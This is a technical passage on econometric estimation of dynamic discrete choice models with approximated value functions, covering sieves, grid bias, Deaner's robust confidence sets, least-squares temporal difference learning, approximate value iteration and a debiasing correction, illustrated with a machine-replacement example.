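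Ackerberg and colleagues showed that the bound is wrong, and argued that even a correct one would be irrelevant to estimation. In their example with y = γ + δ + v, they derived the sharpest possible bound on the difference between the two likelihoods. The bound grows exponentially with n if the standard deviation of the noise is below 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, and shrinks towards zero if the standard deviation is larger. Measuring y in centimetres instead of metres could therefore make a growing bound shrink. The estimate of γ is wrong by exactly δ in both cases, because it depends on where the likelihood reaches its maximum and not on the likelihood's height.

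For maximum likelihood more generally, Ackerberg and colleagues prove three results:

- With a fixed approximation, the difference between the pseudo-true value and the true θ is at most a constant times the approximation error.
- If the approximation error goes to zero at any rate, the estimate is consistent.
- If the error shrinks faster than 1/√n, the estimate has the same asymptotic distribution as exact maximum likelihood, and the usual confidence intervals are valid.

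When the sample grows from 1,000 to 100,000 observations, the approximation error has to fall by more than a factor of 10. Under the 2006 bound, it would have had to fall by more than a factor of 100. If the error shrinks at exactly the rate 1/√n, the bias remains a fixed number of standard errors and coverage settles below 95 per cent. If it shrinks more slowly, coverage still falls to zero, even though the estimate is consistent.

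The proofs are for a static model with independent observations, and Ackerberg and colleagues suspect but do not prove that the results extend to dynamic models. They also require the approximation error to be small in the log-likelihood and in its first two derivatives with respect to θ. A computed likelihood that is nearly right everywhere but wiggles as θ changes could still have its maximum in the wrong place.

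An analyst rarely knows how fast the error is shrinking. Bugni and Ura (2019), in *Inference in dynamic discrete choice problems under local misspecification*, study inference when specification errors in a DDC model vanish at an arbitrary and unknown rate.

Even the 1/√n requirement is hard to meet when there are several state variables. If the value function is smooth and an analyst interpolates linearly between N grid points for each variable, the error is roughly proportional to 1/N². Ignoring constants, N must then grow faster than n^(1/4). With 10,000 observations, this means more than 10 points per variable, or more than 100,000 grid points for five variables. If the analyst instead treats the value as constant within each cell, the error is proportional to 1/N, and the same calculation gives more than 100 cells per variable, or more than 10 billion for all five.

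### Interpolation and sieves

Economists have long tried to use fewer points. In the 1990s, Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin developed an interpolation method for problems that end at a known date, such as a working life. The analyst works backwards from the last period. In each period, they simulate the value of the future at a sample of states, fit a regression to the results and use its predictions for the other states. Many researchers later used this method, but it proved unreliable in some settings.

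The usual check is a Monte Carlo experiment, in which researchers simulate data with a known θ and see whether the method recovers it. Deaner (2020), in *Approximation-Robust Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice*, points out that the findings apply only to the simulated model. Simulating the data also requires an accurate solution, so researchers can run the check only on problems small enough not to need the approximation. Deaner also notes that the Bellman equation with interpolation is generally not a contraction, so repeated substitution may not converge.

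A sieve is a family of approximations, such as polynomials of increasing degree, that becomes more flexible as the analyst adds terms. Peter Arcidiacono, Patrick Bayer, Federico Bugni and Jonathan James used sieves in 2013 to approximate the optimal value function, repeatedly fitting a linear combination of basis functions to the Bellman equation. The analyst can choose the terms before seeing any data, but has to use more of them as the sample grows for the bias to become negligible relative to the standard error.

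Luo and Sang (2022), in *Penalized Sieve Estimation of Structural Models*, estimate the sieve coefficients and θ together. They choose both to maximise

log-likelihood of the data − ω × violation of the model's equations

For a dynamic choice model, the second term would measure how far the sieve is from solving the Bellman equation. If its weight ω is small, the approximate solution can fit noise in the data. As ω grows, the solution depends almost entirely on the model. With one coefficient for each unknown and an infinite ω, the method becomes Su and Judd's constrained maximisation. Luo and Sang prove that if ω and the number of terms grow at suitable rates, the estimate of θ is consistent, asymptotically normal and as precise as maximum likelihood, with standard errors from the usual information matrix.

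One test of the sieve method used a monopolist whose price solves an equation with no elementary solution. The test simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each, with a true parameter of 1. The sieve method, using six basis functions, and exact maximum likelihood both gave an average estimate of 1.005 with a standard deviation of 0.120. A two-step method that first estimated the price curve from the data did worse, averaging 0.966 with a standard deviation of 0.133.

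This was an easy problem with a single explanatory variable. Using six functions for each of five variables, and all their products, would require 7,776 coefficients. The standard errors also assume that the sieve is accurate enough, so an analyst can't tell from them whether it has too few terms. Luo and Sang (2025) present a later version of the method, with the same three large-sample properties, in *Efficient Estimation of Structural Models via Sieves*.

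### What a coarse grid costs

Adusumilli and Eckardt compared a coarse grid with value functions learned directly from observed transitions. They simulated firms deciding whether to enter a market. Each firm's profit depended on five continuous variables, such as its productivity and conditions affecting its costs, and on whether it had been in the market in the previous period. The discount factor was 0.95. They estimated seven parameters from two periods of data on 3,000 firms and repeated the simulation and estimation 1,000 times.

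For the grid, they split each of the five variables at its median. Some cells were empty, so they merged two variables into one, which left 16 cells. They estimated choice and transition probabilities from the frequencies in each cell. The mean squared error, summed over the seven parameters, was 1.109. With learned value functions it was between 0.067 and 0.105, depending on the method.

Mean squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance. The squares of the seven reported biases add up to 0.62, which is 56 per cent of the grid's total mean squared error. More data would reduce the variance, but with the same cells the total would stay near 0.62 or above. Even with unlimited data, the grid would have about six times the error that the worst learned method had with 3,000 firms.

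One of the profit parameters had a true value of −1, but the estimates from the grid averaged −0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The bias is 2.5 standard deviations. If the estimates are roughly normal and the standard errors are accurate, a 95 per cent interval would contain the true value in only about 30 per cent of samples. With four times as many firms, the interval would almost never contain it.

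The grid in this comparison is very crude, and its cells also distort the choice and transition probabilities, so not all of the bias comes from the value function. Adusumilli and Eckardt tried other feasible groupings, but these did not improve the results. A finer grid would reduce the distortion but leave more cells with few firms or none. The fastest learned method took a third of a second per dataset, compared with 0.94 seconds for the grid.

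### Simulating the future instead

Learned value functions are also approximations. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, Khwaja and Srivastava (2026) criticise methods that combine temporal-difference learning with basis functions, including Adusumilli and Eckardt's. They point out that the long-run error of such methods can be 1/(1 − β) times the smallest error possible with the same basis functions, a factor that grows as β approaches 1.

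They avoid basis functions by simulating future paths. In the older version, the analyst starts from a state and action, simulates many paths using the estimated choice and transition probabilities, and averages their discounted rewards. The paths must be long when the agent is patient. After 100 periods, a path with constant rewards has accumulated 99.4 per cent of its total discounted value if β is 0.95, but only 1 per cent if β is 0.9999.

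Khwaja and Srivastava change the older method to update the value of every state and action that a path visits, not just the one where it starts. They also stop adding up rewards after one or a few steps and use the current estimate of the next value in place of the rest of the path. In simulations of machine replacement and food purchases, the new method was up to three or four orders of magnitude more accurate than the older one, with paths up to ten times shorter. It was 6 to 14 times faster in a problem with 5.77 million states, and the speedup rose to a factor of 70 as β approached 1.

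These comparisons are with the older simulation method, so they don't show that the new method is better than a learned value function. The factor of 1/(1 − β) is a worst case for the value function as a whole, and the error in the differences that determine θ may be much smaller. Simulation also needs a model of the transitions and a list of discrete states, which reintroduces the grid if the variables are continuous.

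### Intervals that allow for the approximation

Deaner accepts that the value function will be wrong and widens the confidence interval to allow for it. The method works with any approximation and has four steps:

1. For each trial θ, calculate an approximate value function by any method.
2. Use its Bellman error to find a bound on the error in the value differences between actions.
3. For each observed choice, calculate the highest and lowest probability that this bound allows. The probability is highest when the other actions have the lowest future values that the bound permits. Adding up the logarithms gives an upper and a lower log-likelihood, and the exact one must lie between them.
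4. Find the largest value that the lower log-likelihood takes for any θ. Keep every θ whose upper log-likelihood reaches that value, or falls short of it by no more than the usual margin for sampling error.

The set computed without the margin for sampling error must contain the exact maximum likelihood estimate. Adding the margin gives a confidence set that contains the standard one based on the exact solution. If the standard set would have the right coverage, the wider set has at least that coverage, however bad the approximation is. One formula in the paper swaps the upper and lower likelihoods, which would make the set too small, but the simulations use the correct version.

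To compute the bound in the second step, the analyst applies the Bellman equation once more, finds the largest resulting change in the difference between any two continuation values, and multiplies it by a factor of at most 1/(1 − β). The factor is smaller if the actions lead to similar next states. In the machine example, keeping and replacing lead to different states with certainty, so the factor takes its maximum value of 10. This table shows the bound at the true costs as the soft Bellman equation is applied repeatedly, starting from a constant continuation value.

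| Rounds | Value gap | Actual error | Deaner's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.701 | 8.14 |
| 1 | 0.814 | 0.113 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.705 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

The bound is about twelve times the actual error in each row. With a constant continuation value, the confidence set would contain the true cost but be far too wide to use. But after three rounds, the bound allows an error of less than 0.05 in the replacement cost, which is small compared with the standard error of 0.139 for 1,000 decisions in each state.

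Deaner tested the method on a modified version of Rust's bus model with continuous mileage and a discount factor of 0.8. The owner chose between running an engine and repairing it, and a repair reduced the engine's effective mileage. The next-period mileage distributions of repaired and unrepaired engines overlapped, so the factor was 1.8 instead of 5. The table gives the share of 500 simulations in which each 95 per cent confidence set contained both true costs.

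| Grid points used to approximate the value function | Standard set | Deaner's set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.2% | 100% |
| 100 | 94.2% | 100% |
| 500 | 93.8% | 99.6% |

With 10 grid points, Deaner's set was impractically large, so an analyst would have known to use a finer grid. With 500, it was only slightly larger than the standard set. The mean squared error of the estimates barely reflected the problem: it was 0.023 with 10 grid points and 0.022 with 500. A likely reason is that the two estimated costs tend to rise and fall together, so the data determine some combination of them much more precisely than either cost alone. A small bias in that combination can greatly reduce the coverage of a joint confidence set while adding little to the mean squared error.

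The method is harder to use when agents are patient. With the same overlap between next states but a discount factor of 0.9999, the factor in Deaner's bound would be about 2,000. To limit the possible error in a value difference to 0.01, the analyst would need a Bellman error of about 0.000005. The method also treats the estimated transition probabilities as known, so the wider intervals do not account for errors in them.

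## How does least-squares temporal difference learning approximate the value function?

Most of the approximations described so far need transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate when the state has many variables. Adusumilli and Eckardt avoid estimating them by using temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that Richard Sutton introduced in 1988. It learns the value of a state by comparing it with the value of the state that actually came next. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which Adusumilli and Eckardt call the linear semi-gradient method, makes all these comparisons at once by solving a small system of linear equations.

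### The two functions to be learned

LSTD estimates the functions h and g in Q(s,a) = h(s,a)·θ + g(s,a), as Hotz and Miller's method does. Each component of h is the expected discounted total of the feature that matches one parameter in θ, and g is the expected discounted total of future shocks.

In the machine example, an owner who keeps a worn machine can expect discounted totals of 4.67 periods of running a worn machine, 3.10 replacements and 5.61 in favourable shocks. With a wear cost of 1 and a replacement cost of 2, the value of keeping the machine is −4.67 − 6.21 + 5.61 = −5.27, which matches the Q calculated earlier from the soft Bellman equation.

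Both functions describe what happens when the agent follows the policy seen in the data, so the analyst only has to evaluate a fixed policy. This is a linear problem and much easier than finding the best policy.

### Deriving the formula

Least-squares temporal difference learning approximates each component of h separately. The analyst chooses k basis functions, such as powers of mileage and their products with the action, and collects them in a vector φ(s,a). The approximation of a component is φ(s,a)·ω, where ω contains k unknown weights.

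If h were observable, an ordinary regression of h on φ would give the weights. It isn't, because it includes the whole future, but it equals the current feature plus the discounted expectation of h at the next state and action. Let Γ be the operator that applies this recursion to a guess f:

Γ[f](s,a) = z(s,a) + β E[f(s′,a′) | s,a]

The true h satisfies h = Γ[h]. An approximation φ·ω generally can't satisfy this equation, because applying Γ to a combination of basis functions usually produces something that isn't such a combination. LSTD therefore adds a projection P, which replaces any function with its least-squares fit on the basis functions, and looks for weights that satisfy

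φ·ω = P Γ[φ·ω]

A least-squares fit leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every regressor. The condition is therefore the same as

E[ φ(s,a) { z(s,a) + β φ(s′,a′)·ω − φ(s,a)·ω } ] = 0

The expression in braces is the temporal-difference error. It is the feature collected now, plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action, minus the estimate for the current ones. The condition is linear in ω, so the solution is

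ω = E[ φ(s,a) (φ(s,a) − β φ(s′,a′))ᵀ ]⁻¹ E[ φ(s,a) z(s,a) ]

To get an estimate, the analyst replaces the expectations with sample averages. The result is an instrumental-variables regression of z on φ(s,a) − βφ(s′,a′), with φ(s,a) as the instruments.

The formula requires only each observed state and action and the state and action that followed, so two periods per agent are enough. A sample average replaces the conditional expectation over next states, which lets the analyst estimate θ without modeling the transitions. Adusumilli and Eckardt point out that a counterfactual prediction may still require a transition model.

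To estimate g, the analyst replaces z with −β log π̂(a′|s′), the discounted average shock of the next choice. π̂ is an estimate of the choice probabilities, for instance from a logistic regression. As in the classical method, small errors in π̂ have little effect on the estimate of g, because the average of log π̂(a′|s′) over the agent's actual choices is largest when π̂ is correct and so changes little near that point.

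### A calculation by hand

Suppose that 1,000 observations of the machine owner match the model's long-run frequencies.

| Current choice | Observations | Followed by keeping | Followed by replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 661 | 391 | 270 |
| Replace | 339 | 270 | 69 |

Of the 661 machines that the owner kept, 391 were worn. We want the expected discounted number of periods with a worn machine running, so the feature is 1 when the owner keeps a worn machine and 0 otherwise. (The wear cost multiplies this total with a minus sign.) Start with only two basis functions, one equal to 1 for keeping and the other equal to 1 for replacing. Summing over the observations instead of averaging, the matrix in the formula has these entries:

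- keep, keep: 661 − 0.9 × 391 = 309.1
- keep, replace: −0.9 × 270 = −243
- replace, keep: −0.9 × 270 = −243
- replace, replace: 339 − 0.9 × 69 = 276.9

The vector on the right is (391, 0), since the feature is never 1 when the owner replaces. The determinant is 309.1 × 276.9 − 243² = 26,541, and inverting the matrix gives

ω(keep) = 391 × 276.9 / 26,541 = 4.08

ω(replace) = 391 × 243 / 26,541 = 3.58

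The table compares these weights with the true totals and with the best possible fit using the same two functions.

| | Keep new | Keep worn | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| True total | 3.67 | 4.67 | 3.22 |
| LSTD, two functions | 4.08 | 4.08 | 3.58 |
| Best fit, two functions | 4.26 | 4.26 | 3.22 |
| LSTD, three functions | 3.67 | 4.67 | 3.22 |

With two basis functions, LSTD doesn't find the best fit, because it uses its own imperfect estimates as the values of the next choices. Its root-mean-square error is 0.47, compared with 0.40 for the best fit. Neither approximation can be used to estimate the wear cost, because both give the same total for keeping a new machine as for keeping a worn one. Adding the feature itself as a third basis function, equal to 1 when the owner keeps a worn machine, makes the result exact. Including each feature in the basis for its own total is an easy precaution,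 and Adusumilli and Eckardt do this for entry costs in their simulations.

### One basis function per cell

If states are discrete, the analyst can use a separate basis function for every combination of state and action. The projection then has no effect, because such a basis can represent any function. The LSTD condition holds separately in every cell:

ĥ(s,a) = z(s,a) + β × the average of ĥ(s′,a′) over the observations that follow (s,a)

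The classical conditional choice probability (CCP) estimator solves the same equation, calculating the average by multiplying the observed frequency of each next state by the observed frequency of each choice in that state. Adusumilli and Eckardt conclude that the two estimates of h are numerically identical, and the same argument applies to g. The estimates of θ are therefore identical too. In this case LSTD is Hotz and Miller's method written as a regression, so the classical guarantees apply to it.

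The equality is exact if the classical estimator takes the joint frequencies of the next state and action from the data. If it instead estimates choice frequencies from all visits to a state, small differences can remain, because the choices that follow one state-action cell needn't match the overall frequencies. These differences have no first-order effect on θ, because at the true parameters Q(s′,a′) − log π(a′|s′) equals V(s′) for every action. Its average over next actions therefore doesn't depend on how the sample weights them.

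### How large the error can be

With continuous states, a finite basis usually can't represent h exactly. Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that the root-mean-square error of the LSTD estimate is at most of the order

(1 − β)⁻¹ ( k/√n + k^(−α) )

The first term in the brackets is sampling error, which grows with the number of basis functions k. The second is approximation error, which shrinks as k grows. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

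- The basis functions are bounded, and none is nearly a combination of the others.
- The features are bounded, and the states lie in a bounded, closed region.
- The best fit with k basis functions differs from h by at most a constant times k^(−α). For polynomials and splines, α is the number of continuous derivatives of h divided by the number of state variables.
- The number of basis functions grows with the sample, but slowly enough that k²/n goes to zero.

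For g, the choice probabilities must also be bounded away from zero, and the analyst must estimate them with an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). The proof uses cross-fitting, in which the analyst estimates the choice probabilities on one half of the data and g on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results.

Suppose α is 2 and ignore the constants. With 10,000 observations, the best k is 6 and the expression in brackets is about 0.088. With a million, the best k is 13 and the expression is about 0.019. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the error by a factor of less than 5, whereas a standard error would fall by a factor of 10. The error falls even more slowly if h has fewer derivatives relative to the number of state variables.

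The factor of 1/(1 − β) comes from the way LSTD uses its own estimates. Let ĥ be the LSTD solution with unlimited data. Since h = Γ[h] and ĥ = PΓ[ĥ],

‖h − ĥ‖ ≤ ‖h − P[h]‖ + ‖PΓ[h] − PΓ[ĥ]‖ ≤ ‖h − P[h]‖ + β ‖h − ĥ‖

Here ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size of a function. Rearranging shows that the error of ĥ is at most 1/(1 − β) times the error of the best fit.

Khwaja and Srivastava's criticism of basis-function methods rests on this factor, but the inequality is loose. The error of the best fit is at right angles to every combination of basis functions, so the first step can use Pythagoras's theorem instead of the simple sum, which reduces the factor to 1/√(1 − β²). For β = 0.95 this is 3.2 instead of 20, and for β = 0.9999 it is 71 instead of 10,000. In the hand calculation with two functions and β = 0.9, the bounds are 10 and 2.3, and the actual ratio is 1.19.

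### Why the estimates do not diverge

Temporal-difference learning has a reputation for instability. In its usual form, a program goes through the data and after each observation adjusts the weights slightly in the direction

{ z(s,a) + β φ(s′,a′)·ω − φ(s,a)·ω } φ(s,a)

This is called a semi-gradient because it ignores the effect of ω on the estimate for the next period. Rawat and Rust cite counterexamples by Leemon Baird and by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy in which the weights grow without limit. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the cause the "deadly triad", which combines an approximate value function, targets that contain the program's own estimates, and data generated by a different policy from the one the program is evaluating.

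For example, suppose situation A always leads to situation B, and B always leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the true values are too. The only basis function equals 1 in A and 2 in B, and β is 0.9. If the weight is currently 1, the estimates are 1 for A and 2 for B. An observation of A has a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is above 1, so the weight rises. An observation of B also has a target of 1.8, which is below 2, so the weight falls. If more than a third of the observations are of A, the weight grows without bound instead of converging to zero.

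In the long run, this process is always in B, and data with that pattern would cause no trouble. The same is true in general. Take any combination of basis functions f = φ·ω, and write f′ for its value at the next state and action. The matrix that LSTD inverts satisfies

ωᵀ E[φ(φ − βφ′)ᵀ] ω = E[f²] − β E[f f′] ≥ (1 − β) E[f²]

The inequality holds because f and f′ have the same mean square when the data come from the long-run distribution of the agent's own behaviour, so E[f f′] can't exceed E[f²]. The right-hand side is positive, so the matrix is invertible and the repeated small adjustments would converge. Adusumilli and Eckardt adapt this result from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

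Estimating θ meets the condition because h and g describe the policy that generated the data. LSTD also solves for the weights directly, so it makes no repeated adjustments that could diverge.

Problems can return when an analyst wants the value of a different policy, such as the predicted response to a reform, because the data no longer come from that policy. Rawat and Rust cite a remedy by Lars van der Laan and Nathan Kallus for a related method that repeatedly fits regressions. The remedy reweights the data to resemble the new policy's long-run behaviour before fitting the regressions.

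The starting states also matter. In a short panel where every bus begins with a new engine, the observations don't follow the long-run distribution, even though the policy is the right one. With a small basis, this can change Adusumilli and Eckardt's error bounds by more than the constant factor they argue for. In the example, if exactly a third of the observations are of A, the matrix is zero and LSTD has no unique solution. Near that share, a small amount of noise in the features would produce very large weights. If B occasionally led back to A, the critical share would move slightly but still exist. Either a separate basis function for each situation or data from the long-run distribution would solve the problem.

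### Learning values by repeated regression

LSTD requires the analyst to choose the basis functions, and there must be far fewer of them than observations. Adusumilli and Eckardt offer a second method, approximate value iteration (AVI), that allows almost any prediction algorithm:

1. Start with a guess for h, such as the average of the feature divided by 1 − β.
2. For each observation, calculate the current guess at the next state and action.
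3. Train the algorithm to predict this number from the current state and action.
4. Multiply the prediction by β, add the known feature z(s,a), and use the result as the new guess.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the guess barely changes.

The algorithm in step 3 might be a neural network or a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each split the data into cells. The same steps give g after the obvious changes.

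If the predictions in the machine example were perfect, AVI would converge quickly. The starting guess for the wear total is 3.91 for every choice. After one round, the estimates are 3.52 for replacing a machine or keeping a new one, and 4.52 for keeping a worn one. After three rounds, they are all within about 0.01 of the true totals.

Real predictions have errors, which carry over from round to round. If eⱼ is the prediction error in round j, then, since Γ shrinks distances by at least the factor β,

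‖h − ĥⱼ‖ ≤ β ‖h − ĥⱼ₋₁‖ + eⱼ

An error made ten rounds ago therefore adds at most β¹⁰ times its original size to the current error. If no round has an error above e, the errors add up to at most e/(1 − β). The rest of the bound is the error in the starting guess, which is multiplied by β each round.

Adusumilli and Eckardt suggest 20 fits as a default, counting the starting guess. With β = 0.95, the bound implies that up to 0.95¹⁹, or 38 per cent, of the initial error can remain, and guaranteeing a reduction to 1 per cent would take 90 rounds. The bound is pessimistic when the starting guess has roughly the right level, as the machine example shows. But a small change between rounds doesn't prove convergence. If the last change was 1 per cent of the standard deviation of ĥ, the remaining error could be up to 19 per cent of that standard deviation, even without any prediction errors. Starting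 from the LSTD estimate reduces the risk of stopping too early and takes little extra computation.

### Why the theory covers neural networks only under AVI

The target stays fixed while the algorithm trains in each round of AVI, so each round is an ordinary regression and theorems about regression apply to it. Adusumilli and Eckardt use a result by Max Farrell, Tengyuan Liang and Sanjog Misra, who bounded the error of neural networks of suitable width and depth. If the true function has γ continuous derivatives and there are d state variables, the error shrinks at the rate n^(−γ/(2(γ+d))), apart from logarithmic factors. Substituting this rate into the recursion gives a bound for the whole procedure.

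With semi-gradients, changing the weights also changes the target. This is manageable with a linear basis because the functions it can represent form a linear space, and projecting onto that space never increases distances. The functions a neural network can represent don't form such a space, and the direction of each adjustment depends on the current weights, so the derivation of the LSTD formula fails at the projection step. Reinforcement learning researchers often train networks with semi-gradients anyway, but Adusumilli and Eckardt write that extending their analysis to this case appears difficult.

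The theorem for AVI relies on the unusual assumption that applying Γ to any bounded function, however jagged, produces a smooth one. This matters because each round's estimate is used to compute the target for the next, and a random forest's estimate is a step function. Averaging over random next states smooths out the steps if the features and the transition probabilities vary smoothly with the current state. If a continuous variable evolves deterministically, like a loan balance with fixed repayments, there may be no averaging and the assumption can fail. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, which no practical algorithm guarantees.

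For functions with a given number of derivatives, the LSTD bound shrinks at the same rate as the neural network's, n^(−γ/(2(γ+d))), with α = γ/d and the best choice of k. AVI's advantages over LSTD are more practical. A random forest doesn't need a list of basis functions, and some algorithms can handle more state variables than observations if only a few of the variables matter. But AVI takes longer to compute. In the single-firm simulation, it took 45 seconds per dataset with a random forest, while LSTD took a third of a second.

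### Five firms in a market

LSTD saves the most computation in games, where each player's future payoffs depend on what the others do. The classical estimators have to average over every combination of the rivals' actions, whereas LSTD averages over the actions observed in the data.

Adusumilli and Eckardt simulated five firms that decide each period whether to be active in a market. An active firm's profit is

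θ₁ log(market size) − θ₂ log(1 + number of active rivals) − θ₃ − θ₄ × (1 if the firm was inactive last period) + shock

The true values were 1 for market size, 1 for rivals, 1.7 for the fixed cost and 1 for the entry cost, and β was 0.95. Each dataset covered two periods in either 1,000 or 3,000 separate markets, and there were 1,000 simulations. The basis consisted of polynomials in log market size and the number of rivals active in the previous period, and those polynomials multiplied by the firm's own action. The table shows the average estimate of the rival effect θ₂, with standard deviations in parentheses.

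| Polynomial | Basis functions | 1,000 markets | 3,000 markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second order | 12 | 0.90 (0.53) | 0.96 (0.29) |
| Third order | 20 | 0.69 (0.48) | 0.89 (0.28) |
| Fourth order | 30 | 0.51 (0.42) | 0.82 (0.27) |

The richest basis, fourth-order polynomials, gives the worst estimates. With 1,000 markets, its estimates of the effect of competition average only half the true effect. This bias can't come from a basis that is too small, because each polynomial basis includes all the terms of the lower-order ones.

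Overfitting is a more likely cause. With more weights to estimate, ĥ contains more noise, and noise in an explanatory variable tends to pull its coefficient towards zero. This would also explain why the estimates become less spread out as the basis grows. Tripling the number of markets reduced the bias by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.7, close to the factor of 3 expected if the bias is proportional to the variance of the noise. A bias from a fixed approximation error would hardly have changed.

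The estimated entry cost averaged 1.02 with all three polynomials and both sample sizes, which fits Adusumilli and Eckardt's description of their method as fairly robust to the choice of basis. The description fits the rival effect less well, and that is usually the effect researchers studying competition want to measure. The estimated effect of market size also fell, from 0.97 to 0.86 with 1,000 markets. These estimates do not include the correction for first-stage errors that Adusumilli and Eckardt derive for inference on θ.

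### Choosing the basis

In practice the analyst doesn't know the true parameters and needs another way to choose between the polynomials. Adusumilli and Eckardt propose a form of cross-validation. The analyst estimates ω on one part of the data, calculates the temporal-difference errors on the rest, and picks the basis with the smallest mean squared error. Overfitted weights do badly on this test because they fit noise in the first part of the data.

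In ten simulated datasets with 1,000 markets, the test always chose the second-order polynomial, which also gave the most accurate estimates of θ overall. With 3,000 markets, the scores were very similar, and the test again favoured the second order. This is encouraging, but the smallest basis was the best in both cases, so the simulation didn't show whether the method would choose a larger basis when the data required it.

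It might not always do so. Rawat and Rust show, for the version with a maximum, that the mean squared temporal-difference error exceeds the squared Bellman error by the variance term that GLADIUS subtracts with its second network. The test therefore favours estimates that vary little, whether or not they are right.

In the machine example with unlimited data, the exact wear totals have a mean squared temporal-difference error of 0.281, all from the variance. The two-function approximation, which can't distinguish keeping a new machine from keeping a worn one, has a squared Bellman error of 0.160 and a variance term of 0.043, for a total of 0.203. An analyst using cross-validation would therefore choose the two-function basis over the exact one and be unable to estimate the wear cost.

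Ordinary cross-validation avoids the problem within a single round of AVI because every candidate predicts the same target, so the target's variance is the same for all of them. An analyst using LSTD could apply the same test by fixing one estimate of the next values and comparing how well each basis predicts them on new data.

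## How can valid confidence intervals be obtained with a learned value function?

LSTD and AVI produce the estimates ĥ and ĝ without a model of the transitions. When the state variables are continuous, the errors in these estimates usually shrink more slowly than 1/√n. The estimate of θ can still have a standard error of order 1/√n and a valid confidence interval, but only if small errors in ĥ and ĝ barely affect it. The pseudo-likelihood does not generally have this property, so Adusumilli and Eckardt derive a correction that adds it.

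### What happens without a correction

The simplest estimator inserts ĥ and ĝ into the pseudo-likelihood and maximises it over θ. This "plug-in" estimate sets the average score to zero. The score of one choice is the feature total of the chosen action minus the average total over all actions:

m(s,a) = h(s,a) − Σ π(b|s) h(s,b), summing over actions b

Let e(s,a) be the error in the learned value Q̂ = ĥ·θ + ĝ. If Q̂ is too high for one action, the model predicts that action too often, and the average score at the true θ moves from zero to about −E[m e]. The estimate has to move to compensate, which gives

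bias ≈ −E[m mᵀ]⁻¹ E[m e]

As with a fixed approximation, the bias is proportional to the error in the value function. That error now shrinks as the sample grows, but more slowly than the standard error. If it shrinks like n^(−1/3), for example, the bias is, ignoring constants, about 5 standard errors with 10,000 observations and 10 with a million.

The error comes largely from the transitions. LSTD and AVI don't estimate transition probabilities explicitly, but h depends on them because it is an expectation over future states. If machines happen to wear out unusually fast in the sample, ĥ has the same kind of error as if the analyst had used the wrong transition probabilities. Such errors bias the estimate of θ in direct proportion to their size.

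### Why errors in the choice probabilities matter less

Errors in π̂, the estimated choice probabilities, do much less harm. They affect ĝ only through the estimated shock of the next choice. Given the next state, the average of this shock over the agent's actual choices is

−Σ π(a′|s′) log π̂(a′|s′)

If π̂(a′|s′) rises slightly from its true value, this sum changes by −π/π̂ = −1 times the rise. This rate is the same for every action, and the changes in the probabilities must add up to zero, so the first-order change in the sum is zero. The sum is smallest when π̂ = π, where it equals the entropy of the agent's policy.

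For a worn machine, the true replacement probability is 0.409 and the average shock is 0.676. Using an estimate of 0.459 instead would understate the shock for replacing by 0.115 and overstate the shock for keeping by 0.088. These errors nearly cancel when weighted by how often the owner makes each choice, leaving the average 0.005 too high. An estimate of 0.509 would make the average 0.020 too high, so doubling the error in the probability quadruples its effect. Adusumilli and Eckardt therefore need no separate correction for the estimated choice probabilities π̂, as long as their error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4).

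### Adding the temporal-difference error

The plug-in estimate ignores some information about the quality of Q̂. If Q̂ is correct, it satisfies its recursion on average after every state and action. For one observation, the temporal-difference error of the whole value is

δ = z(s,a)·θ − β log π(a′|s′) + β Q̂(s′,a′) − Q̂(s,a)

An average of δ that differs from zero after some state and action is a sign that Q̂ is wrong. The corrected score adds a multiple of this error:

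ζ = m(s,a) + λ(s,a) δ

With several parameters, λ has one component for each. It solves a recursion that runs backwards in time:

λ(s,a) = −m(s,a) + β E[λ(s₋,a₋) | s,a]

Here s₋ and a₋ are the state and action of the previous period.

To see why this works, suppose again that Q̂ has a small error e. The average of λδ changes by

E[λ(s,a) {β e(s′,a′) − e(s,a)}]

If the data come from the long-run distribution, the next state and action have the same distribution as the current ones. We can therefore move the first term back by one period, so that e refers to the current state and action and λ to the previous ones. Adding the change in the score, −E[m e], gives a total change in the average of ζ of

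E[ e(s,a) { −m(s,a) + β E[λ(s₋,a₋) | s,a] − λ(s,a) } ]

The expression in the outer braces is zero when λ solves the backward recursion. Any error e then has no first-order effect, so the analyst doesn't need to know its form.

Repeated substitution shows that λ is the negative of the expected sum of the current score, β times the previous score, β² times the one before, and so on. Past scores enter because a mistake in the recursion at one state and action also distorts the value of every earlier choice that could have led there. This distortion is multiplied by β for each period further back, and λ adds up the effects of all these distortions on the equation for θ.

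### The correction in the machine example

Suppose the analyst knows that the wear cost is 1 and estimates only the replacement cost, whose true value is 2. The data are unlimited and ĥ is correct, but ĝ is 0.1 too high whenever the owner replaces a machine. The plug-in estimate converges to 2.119. The fitted model still reproduces both replacement rates exactly, so the mistake can be detected from the temporal-difference errors but not from the fit.

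| Choice | Share of observations | Score m | λ | Average δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep new | 27.0% | 0.171 | 0.234 | 0.037 |
| Replace new | 6.9% | −0.673 | 1.078 | −0.082 |
| Keep worn | 39.1% | 0.345 | −0.553 | 0.037 |
| Replace worn | 27.0% | −0.499 | 0.291 | −0.082 |

The λ for keeping a worn machine illustrates the backward recursion. A machine is worn only if the owner kept it last period, and the average λ over all decisions to keep is −0.231. The λ for keeping a worn machine is therefore −0.345 + 0.9 × (−0.231) = −0.553.

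The average of λδ over the four rows is −0.0181. The analyst therefore solves for the replacement cost at which the average score is +0.0181 instead of zero, which is 2.002. The next table shows the same calculation for larger errors in ĝ.

| Error in ĝ | Plug-in estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.119 | 2.002 |
| 0.2 | 2.237 | 2.006 |
| 0.4 | 2.474 | 2.021 |

Doubling the error doubles the bias of the plug-in estimate and roughly quadruples the much smaller bias of the corrected one.

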